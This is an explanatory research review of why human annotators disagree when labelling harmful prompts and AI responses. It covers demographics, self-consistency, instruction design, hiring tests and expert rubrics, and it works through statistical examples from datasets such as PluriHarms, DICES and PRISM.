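Suppose two annotators read the question about opening a lock with everyday items. Both believe that a model should help people who are locked out but not burglars, and that it should decline if more than one sender in ten is a burglar. One of them regularly loses keys, guesses that one sender in a hundred is a burglar, and chooses "comply". The other has been burgled, guesses one in five, and chooses "decline". They disagree only about what share of senders are burglars, which neither of them can check.

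Two annotators who disagree about whether a model should explain how to open a lock might both choose "comply" if the prompt added that the user had lost the key to a garden shed. A third annotator, who thought models should never explain how to open locks, would still choose "decline". Added context can therefore help separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. The separation is imperfect, because a burglar could also claim to own the shed, and annotators differ in how much they trust such claims.

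Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) note in *Who and What?* that existing lists of the causes of disagreement include missing context, but that work on causes in the text itself remains largely theoretical. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement on sensitive prompts would disappear if annotators knew more about the user. Zhang and colleagues' figure of about 20% for underspecified tasks is only loosely related, because it covers cases like a request to pretend to be a database server, where one response describes the server and the other acts as one.

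### How much do annotators' traits explain?

Li and colleagues also collected ten demographic traits from the annotators, such as age, education and politics, and 21 psychological measures, including moral values and empathy, which they condensed into three factors. They then ran separate regressions to see how much of the variance in the ratings different predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
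|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27% |
| Traits of the annotator | 2% |
| Traits and interactions between traits | 7% |
| Prompt features, traits and interactions between the two | About 30% |

Annotators gave higher ratings to prompts involving direct dangers, such as self-harm or harm to children. Those who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The effect of one trait sometimes depended on another. For example, political differences were larger among annotators who had experienced toxicity online.

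The 27% is the share of variance in ratings that prompt features explain. It helps explain why some prompts get higher ratings than others, but not why people disagree about the same prompt, so it doesn't show that the prompt matters more than ten times as much as the person. If all 100 annotators had agreed on the rating for every prompt, prompt features could have explained up to 100% of the variance, even with no disagreement to explain.

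The 2% is also a share of all the variance, and traits could explain only a small part of that. A person's traits are the same for all 150 ratings, so on their own they can explain only why one person's average is higher than another's. If differences between people's averages made up a tenth of all the variance (an invented figure), traits would explain nearly a quarter of the part they could explain.

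On the other hand, the 7% is probably too high, because that regression used 24 predictors for 100 people. On average, 24 columns of random numbers would explain about a quarter (24/99) of the differences between 100 people's averages. The researchers' procedure had also selected these predictors from a longer list because they fitted well.

Traits can also matter for some prompts and not others. Li and colleagues found many such effects, all small. In the largest, people who leaned towards authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content. An increase of one standard deviation in both the trait and the prompt's sexual content raised the rating by an extra 0.036 standard deviations.

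Traits explain only a small share of the differences in ratings, but individuals also have patterns of their own that a model can learn from examples. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from simple habits, such as using only the top half of the scale.

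### Beliefs and identity

Before *PluriHarms*, most evidence on how annotators' characteristics relate to their ratings came from studies of social media posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. Annotators also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including views on race, free speech and tradition.

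Annotators' beliefs were strongly related to their ratings of the anti-Black posts. An annotator's average racism rating correlated at −0.57 with a scale of racist beliefs, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variance in those averages. The average rating also correlated at 0.53 with belief in the harm of hate speech and at −0.44 with conservative politics. Identity mattered less. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

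These correlations are much larger than any in *PluriHarms*, but the test was also more likely to produce large ones. Averaging five ratings reduces random variation, and the questionnaire covered the same subject as the posts.

Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary annotation, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. For anti-Black posts, the beliefs most closely related to the subject were still associated with the ratings, but politics, gender and race no longer had a significant effect.

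The researchers had expected white annotators to rate posts in African American English as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no such difference. Conservative annotators did rate these posts as more racist, especially when they contained a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. The slur's meaning depends on who is talking to whom, which the annotators could not see. Some of this effect may therefore also come from missing context, because annotators with different politics may have imagined different speakers.

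Later studies also link annotators' ratings to their beliefs, but neither conservatives nor liberals are consistently stricter. In the earlier study, conservatives were more lenient about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing, whereas in *PluriHarms* liberals gave lower harm ratings overall.

Maurer and colleagues reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, taking into account that some annotators are generally stricter than others. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. One of these was POPQUORN, where the original researchers had reported demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they accounted for individual strictness. An analysis that doesn't do this treats 50 labels from one strict older man as 50 separate pieces of evidence about older men.

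Some effects appeared only for certain texts. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the offensiveness ratings of older annotators more than those of younger annotators. In another dataset, annotators who cared more about protecting vulnerable people differed consistently from the rest. When the researchers split that dataset's annotators into two random halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects appeared in both. A single study linking a trait to a label is therefore weak evidence that the link will hold for another group of annotators.

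In a third dataset, the attitudes that best predicted toxicity ratings were whether an annotator was happy to see a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. But these attitudes are so similar to the rating itself that they hardly explain it.

### From group averages to individual labels

Groups of annotators can differ on average even when group membership explains very little of the variation in individual labels. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black and white annotators' offensiveness ratings differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen white annotator only about 58% of the time. With groups of equal size, race would explain about 2% of the variance.

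In a simple vote, a difference between groups can explain little of the disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another want a model to refuse a certain prompt. Two people chosen at random would agree 49% of the time if they came from different groups and 52% of the time if they both came from the first group. Almost all of the disagreement would therefore remain if both people came from the first group.

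The "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of treating a group's average as a description of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership could improve predictions of individual toxicity labels. Using 111,780 labels from 5,002 people, they started with a model that had a separate output for each person, then added a component shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

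Real demographic groups did no better than random ones. For men, the model's score (macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weighs toxic and non-toxic labels equally) was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with gender and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. However, the model had already learned from each person's own labels, so demographics might still help to predict a new annotator's labels.

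Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether annotators' demographics help predict how they label texts. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model, on five tasks, including the safety ratings from DICES. For new texts labelled by annotators already in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little, and an ID number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference. The earlier gains came mainly from people with an unusual combination of traits, whose demographic description worked like an ID number.

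*iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, provides some evidence to the contrary. The content of the news explained 13.1% of the variance in how strongly people reacted, and adding a broad set of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6%. Knowing exactly who each person was raised it only to 31.7%. Personal characteristics can evidently explain a lot when the questionnaire is broad and people report their own feelings, but judging harm is a different task.

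Demographic groups may also differ in how they want a model to respond. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models trained on the majority votes of different groups in DICES. The groups differed over whether a chatbot should redirect users gently, refuse directly or give practical advice. But a group's majority vote does not describe every member, and the paper does not claim that identity causes the differences.

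*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, from eight safety datasets. Demographics had a statistically significant effect in six of them, as did annotators' cultural region. But even a small effect can be significant with tens of thousands of ratings, and accounting for either factor reduced the unexplained differences in strictness between annotators by only about 5% on average.

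Annotators can split sharply on particular items even when the average effect is small. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their people held more traditional or more secular values and whether they emphasised survival or self-expression more. All five annotators from the traditional, self-expressive group found a comment criticising the Catholic Church offensive, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive group did.

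A few splits like the one in that example could occur by luck. If five of 13 people object to a comment, the chance that they are exactly the five from one group is 1 in 1,287, and the dataset had 4,453 comments on which groups could be compared.

After accounting for small samples, the researchers estimated that overall, in most of the datasets, a majority of exactly one group would probably consider a given item unsafe for roughly 10% of items. When they required more certainty, the share fell to about 3%. If a developer recruited nobody from the group that objected, the remaining annotators would mark these items safe, and their agreement might look excellent.

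## How can a difference of view be told from an error or an unstable answer?

Suppose a large pool of annotators share one view of every comparison, but each of them mistakenly picks the other response at random 15% of the time. Two annotators agree if both follow the shared view or both depart from it, which happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of comparisons. In another pool, nobody makes mistakes, but on every comparison 85% of people prefer one response and 15% prefer the other. Two people from this pool also agree 74.5% of the time. Kappa is 0.49 for both pools if the responses appear in shuffled order.

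Kappa doesn't distinguish random slips from a lasting division of opinion, but asking the same annotators again does. Self-consistency, the rate at which annotators match their own earlier answers, is 74.5% for those who slip at random and 100% for those who never slip.

Most real data probably contains both slips and differences of view. For comparisons without ties, a simple formula separates them, provided that everyone slips equally often and that slips are unrelated:

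steady kappa = (2 × p_o − 1) / (2 × s − 1)

Here s is self-consistency, and the result is the kappa annotators would reach if each always gave their usual answer. The table applies the formula to an observed agreement of 63%, the level Anthropic found between its researchers and crowd workers. The last column assumes that opinion is evenly split on every item.

| Self-consistency (invented) | Agreement if everyone were steady | Share with the minority view |
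|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 25% |
| 80% | 72% | 17% |
| 68% | 86% | 8% |
| 63% | 100% | 0% |

A developer who knew only the 63% couldn't say whether a quarter of people held the minority view or nobody did.

### What happens when people answer twice

Few preference datasets include repeated comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% consistency where they had first chosen "much better" and 58.6% where they had chosen "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the opposite response. The sample is tiny, and the prompts were the participants' own ChatGPT queries, not selected for sensitivity. Still, if self-consistency is really that low, much of the disagreement in ordinary preference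 data could come from unstable answers.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people talk to four models at once, then both score and rank them. The model with the highest score was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials, though chance alone would give 25%. This isn't quite self-consistency, because scoring and ranking are different tasks. The same people had written down how they wanted AI to behave two years earlier, and 92% said that the description still reflected their preferences. People may hold steady general principles and still waver between particular responses. (It is also easy to agree with one's own old statement, and nearly half of the participants edited theirs.)

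People can split evenly on a moral choice even when their individual answers are stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Six choices appeared twice per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients randomly swapped between left and right. In one choice, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, but was obese and had no dependants. The first patient received 53% of the votes and the second 47%, so two people would agree about half the time and kappa would be close to zero.

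Yet over 20 occasions, individuals gave their own more common answer 86% of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 59%. On the three choices that the researchers designed to be easy, the average was at least 99%. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't show that people are guessing.

### Does an answer reflect a preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should settle this question before they decide how to combine people's answers. They draw on decades of survey research, including Converse's finding in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated with their own earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but gave one anyway. The researchers divide annotators' answers into four types:

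| Type | Where the answer comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | The answer changes when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
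| Measurement artifact | The annotator is inattentive or confused by the task | The score makes no sense for the content, or the answer depends on the order of the options | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes | The answer survives repetition and rewording, and fits related answers | Use it for training and preserve differences between people |

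One study measured how common instability is by comparing ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts in two datasets. It counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people score responses, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The researchers classified each one:

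| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63 and 85 |

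An annotator could find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next. A change in preference is a less plausible explanation for giving the same greeting 10 points and then 100.

*PluriHarms* tested the effect of wording on ratings, using three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. One pair consisted of two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated one version 100 and the other 0. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

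They also report that annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, and that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

### Problems with the inconsistency figures

The 19.9% for PRISM does not measure self-consistency. Of the 136 conflicting pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In most of the rest, a person gave different scores to different responses, as PRISM asked people to do. A robustness check in the paper uses the same similarity threshold but yields 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and a rate of 54.9%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

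The 44 identical cases are better evidence, but some of the repeat ratings may not have been made at different times. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) explains that after the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and that these could occasionally be identical. One of the 44 cases is a long reply about moving on from slavery and racism, which two separate conversations are unlikely to have produced word for word. An annotator who sees two identical replies on one screen might rate them differently because the task seems to call for a difference.

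All 44 cases were also selected because the scores differed, so they can't show how often people gave the same reply similar scores. The researchers then classified the cases using their own judgement. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were almost bound to count as non-attitudes. Because only four cases involved value-laden content, the sample shows little about sensitive topics.

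The *PluriHarms* analysis rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Four of the pairs weren't meant to be equivalent. In one of these, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks which personal details it keeps. The researchers expected the second to be rated more harmful. The 35.7% includes about 106 cases where an annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. Using a stricter count that excludes these cases, the paper reports strong inconsistency in 78 of 673 cases, or 11.6%.

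Annotators may not have seen even the "equivalent" reactor prompts as equivalent, since their average ratings were 79.6 for one and 64.7 for the other. One version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output. If the group as a whole rates one version higher, an annotator who does the same isn't necessarily giving unstable answers.

The researchers chose a threshold of 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's ratings. But in any bell curve, however narrow, 32% of values are more than one standard deviation from the centre. When the researchers used each annotator's own standard deviation as the threshold, on a wider set of *PluriHarms* pairs, 31% of pairs exceeded it. However, 15% exceeded two standard deviations, compared with 5% in a bell curve, so large swings seem more common than ordinary noise would produce.

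#### Does the measure favour strict annotators?

The claim about flipped labels uses a different measure of inconsistency, which involves no repeated or reworded prompts. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a harm theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary overall:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of different severity in *PluriHarms*, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. A ratio near 1 therefore does not necessarily show that the person has no structured view of the theme, as it is supposed to.

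Suppose that Gail and Hal (both invented) rate 100 prompts, 60 of which belong to a harm theme. Gail rates those 60 at 90 and the other 40 at 10. Hal rates only the more dangerous half of the prompts in each theme at 90 and everything else at 10. Gail's ratio is 0 and Hal's is about 1.2, although each would repeat their own ratings if asked again. Hal is classed as inconsistent under this measure for distinguishing between prompts within a theme. Gail's average rating is 58 and Hal's is 34, so removing Hal would make the remaining ratings stricter.

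This could explain at least part of the −0.65 correlation between inconsistency and permissive ratings, but measuring how much would require repeated ratings.

Another problem is that the 18.6% figure seems to add together two separate results. The researchers simulated majority votes by drawing five annotators at a time. Compared with votes from the full pool, 17 of the 150 prompts changed label when they used only the more consistent annotators, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. If so, removing the less consistent annotators would have flipped about 11% of labels. The paper doesn't report how many would have flipped if the researchers had removed half of the annotators at random.

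### Replies to the objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a richer statistical model to absorb the noise, because non-attitudes, constructed preferences and confusing tasks need different remedies. This seems right, since no model can recover a preference that never existed. They add that errors won't average out over many labels if they lean in one direction, but their main evidence for such a lean is the inconsistency ratio.

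The researchers also address the objection that annotators weren't paying attention. They say inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They expect human feedback to remain important in safety training and personalisation, even as developers rely more on answers that a computer can check.

They propose repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. That is cheap, but the 15 to 20 repeats they recommend per person are too few to identify unreliable individuals very well. If someone gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency runs from about 56% to 94%. Pooling all 500 repeats narrows the margin to about four points either way, which is enough to judge the dataset as a whole.

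They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering inconsistent answers would improve a reward model.

### Steady answers can still be wrong

An annotator who believes Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will choose the wrong response every time they see the same comparison, so self-consistency can't distinguish this error from a difference in values. It also can't reveal that two people understand "helpful" differently, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing some annotators.

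One way to find consistent errors is to ask annotators for their reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They later reviewed their own explanations and one another's. The 500 items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Annotators found errors of their own on 188 items (37.6%), and their peers rejected labels on 258 (51.6%).

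A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it withdraws it, but it might be a sincere minority view if only other people reject it, especially on a contested prompt. For example, an annotator who was wrong about who South Africa's president is would presumably change their label when shown a reliable source, whereas one who considers all physical discipline of pets cruel would not.

### Comparing agreement within and across groups

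Disagreement that corresponds to annotators' social groups is unlikely to be purely random. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for this. It measures agreement within a group (in-group cohesion) using Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between the group's members and everyone else (cross-group cohesion) using a similar statistic. The Group Association Index is the first divided by the second, so an index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another.

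A permutation test checks whether a result could be due to chance. It randomly reassigns the annotators' demographic profiles, leaves the ratings as they are, and recalculates the index. Repeating this many times shows how often randomly formed groups produce a value at least as extreme.

They applied the method to the safety ratings in DICES. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone, but some groups defined by ethnicity, or by ethnicity and gender, stood out:

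| Group | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latino annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Each index in the table is significant on its own, but only the one for white men is still significant after correcting for the number of tests. There were only nine white men, and they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

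A group can have a high index without having a distinctive view. Suppose everyone shares one view, but members of one group mislabel 10% of items and everyone else mislabels 20%. Members agree with one another on 82% of items and with outsiders on 74%. If both labels are equally common, cohesion is 0.64 within the group and 0.48 across groups, so the index is 1.33 even though the group differs only in making fewer mistakes. Similarly, the low index for Asian women could mean their views were more varied or their answers were less stable. Repeated items would help to show which.

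An index of 1 doesn't prove that disagreement is noise either, because people can hold stable views unrelated to their age, gender or ethnicity. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that separating disagreement worth keeping from the undesirable kind needs more work.

### When quality filters remove a point of view

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal if it comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Developers need to remove the noise, and the safest checks have only one answer that an attentive person could give. Boerstler and colleagues used patients who would lose years of life from a transplant as checks, and dropped a participant's whole session if they failed one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how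 similar two responses were, and sometimes showed them the same response twice. The annotators gave these identical pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 cases.

Passing these checks shows that annotators are reading, but not that their preferences are settled. One failure might be a lapse, so it is sensible to act only on repeated failures. *Play Favorites* (2025), for example, removed annotators who repeatedly failed and had others redo their work.

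Response times are harder to interpret. A person who rates a long response in two seconds can't have read it. But Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable on choices that felt harder and took longer, so removing fast answers would not remove most of the instability. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators' speed was unrelated to whether they agreed about a tweet.

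The riskiest way to filter annotators is by their agreement with others. Suppose that, in the pool of steady annotators from the start of this section, the same 15% hold the minority view on every item. Each of them agrees with a randomly chosen colleague only 15% of the time, while someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time. A developer who removed the people with the lowest agreement would therefore discard every sincere dissenter before any random clickers. The remaining steady annotators would then agree on every item.

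Less obvious filters can have the same effect. The DICES team removed some people for giving every conversation the same label, which is often a sign of careless work, but someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe would have done the same. A test against experts' labels can also measure whether annotators share the experts' values. Before removing anyone, a developer could repeat some items in a different order and check whether the person's answers stay the same. A sincere dissenter should give mostly the same answers, while someone clicking at random would match their earlier answers only about half the time.

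*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels but preserve systematic disagreement. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation methods. With real annotators, its success would presumably depend on whether their views follow the background traits that the developer recorded.

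### A short diagnostic procedure

A developer with low agreement on sensitive prompts could take these steps:

1. Include a few checks with only one reasonable answer.
2. Give the same people about 5% of their comparisons again, preferably in another session, with the responses in reverse order.
3. Reword some of the prompts without changing what they ask for, and have someone outside the team confirm that they are equivalent.
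4. Compare self-consistency with agreement between annotators, separately for sensitive and ordinary prompts.
5. Where people are steady but disagree, ask both sides for their reasons and show them any relevant facts.

| Outcome | Likely cause | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator repeatedly fails the simple checks | Carelessness or a misunderstood task | Replace the labels, and fix the task if many people fail |
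| Answers change when the same comparison returns | No settled preference, or responses of similar quality | Allow "unsure" or a tie, and give these labels less weight |
| Answers change mainly with the wording or order | Constructed preferences or a flaw in the task | Revise the question and shuffle the order |
| Answers are steady, but annotators change them when shown the facts | Factual error | Correct the labels |
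| Answers are steady, but annotators interpret the criterion differently | Ambiguous instructions | Clarify the instructions and collect new labels |
| Answers are steady, and annotators still disagree about the same facts and criterion | A difference of view | Keep a record of the disagreement instead of treating it as error |

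## Can clearer instructions and the choice of annotators produce agreement?

With detailed enough instructions, strangers will label hateful posts almost identically, and a hiring test can select annotators who think alike. The value of such agreement is less clear, because when a developer writes the answers into the instructions, agreement shows whether annotators can follow the instructions but not whether the answers are good.

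### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing annotators. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply one stated view even if they disagree with it, and under descriptive instructions they give their own view. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones.

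The team tested the difference on 60 crowd workers in the UK, split at random into three groups of 20. All 60 marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another applied detailed written criteria and tried to ignore their own feelings. A control group also judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", but received only a short definition of it as abusive content aimed at a protected group or its members.

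| Instructions | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9% sounds respectable, but the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

The control group, which was given a short definition, agreed no more than annotators who were asked for their opinions. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. This result matters most for preference labelling because Anthropic's early crowd workers had even less guidance than the control group.

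The experiment probably exaggerates how much people disagree about hate speech in general. The researchers chose only posts that had split an earlier panel two to one, and they put equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement.

### One kappa, two meanings

Suppose a developer gets a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 on political prompts. If the instructions were prescriptive, either the annotators didn't apply the rules or the rules didn't cover the prompts, and the developer needs to find out which. If the instructions were descriptive, the low kappa shows that people hold different views about these prompts, though some of the disagreement may still come from carelessness. Röttger and colleagues argue that in this case kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the annotators or the data are.

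Rewriting the instructions until kappa reaches 0.7 would fix a prescriptive dataset but defeat the purpose of a descriptive one, because annotators would stop recording what they think.

The researchers reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and abuse and judged that two fit neither approach. One of these gave annotators a list of criteria, but they still have to rely on their own opinions to apply a criterion such as whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag.

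OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT also mixed prescriptive rules with a request for annotators' own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to value truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They allowed an exception if one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy or legal advice. For borderline cases, they told annotators to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. If two annotators disagreed about a sensitive prompt, one might have misapplied the exception, or they might have wanted different things from an assistant.

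Annotators can also find instructions clear and still disagree. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but the annotators who produced the training data agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons.

Developers can't use agreement to decide which rule to adopt. OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A response that explains how to pick a house lock could win under one order and lose under the other, yet annotators who followed either order perfectly would agree completely with each other.

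Even very long rules leave gaps. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues note that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation. Someone also has to choose which view annotators will apply, and the rules may leave out the views of people who had no part in that choice.

### Single scores or paired choices

The format of the question is also part of the instructions. Developers mostly collect comparisons, partly because earlier researchers argued that they were more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 response pairs from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. Their 33 annotators were taking a graduate computer science course. Each annotator scored single responses from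 1 to 5 for "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined. At a separate time, the same annotator saw the responses in pairs, chose the better one or neither, and said how much better it was. Two annotators labelled each pair in both formats.

Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the paired choices. When the researchers converted the scores into choices, two annotators agreed on 54% of pairs, compared with 59% when they chose directly. These figures give little reason to think either form is more reliable.

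However, annotators disagreed about different items in each form, and the overlap between the most disputed items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this follows from arithmetic. If one person scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 2 and 1, they are three points apart on both responses but agree about which is better.

The choices implied by a person's scores matched that person's direct choices on only 60% of pairs, hardly more often than two different people matched. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure different things, but ordinary inconsistency in people's answers could explain the result just as well. Nobody in the study answered the same form twice, so it has no measure of that inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated an identical comparison preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

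The available labels can also change people's answers. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) gave annotators differently worded versions of the same tasks, including one about offensiveness. Answers shifted noticeably when the labels were replaced or their format changed. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than they affected AI models. A developer who changes the scale partway through a project should therefore be careful about pooling the old labels with the new.

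### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the InstructGPT project, and it used a test with four parts to choose those who would produce the training data:

- Candidates flagged prompts and responses that they considered sensitive, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
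- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they could comfortably identify sensitive speech.

Ouyang and colleagues aimed for at least 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, though these were soft cut-offs. They wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech about many groups, but they couldn't legally hire by demographics, so they included the last question. That question had no pass mark, and they say they made the final choice subjectively.

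Choosing annotators by how closely their labels match the researchers' own selects for opinion when the prompts are contested. Suppose that half the items in such a test are clear-cut and everyone labels them alike. On the other half, 60% of candidates always side with the researchers and 40% always take the opposite view. Two candidates drawn at random will agree on 76% of the items on average. Candidates who share the researchers' view will match their labels on every item, and the rest will match on only half, so a strict 75% cut-off would exclude all the dissenters.

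If a hiring test selected only annotators who shared the researchers' view, the people hired would agree on everything. Had the researchers held the opposite view, the test would have selected an equally unanimous team that gave every contested item the opposite label.

OpenAI's own figures show no sign of such a rise, since the annotators who passed the test agreed slightly less often than a second group who never took it. The company also divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, to check whether the models could predict the preferences of the fifth. They predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same test, so the result reveals little about people who would have failed.

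Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied team even when everyone applies the same rules, because annotators have to use their own judgement on cases the rules don't cover.

### Experts with and without a detailed rubric

Professional training doesn't guarantee agreement either. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists used the same rubric, which had eight factors, each scored from 1 to 5. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, practising, and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores still ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed about most.

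These low correlations make the disagreement look larger than it was. On average, the scores were about half a point from the mean of the three. If most responses deserve similar scores, even small differences between experts can outweigh the differences between responses and lower the correlation. Kappa falls for a similar reason when nearly every prompt is safe.

Correlation was lowest for how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2.

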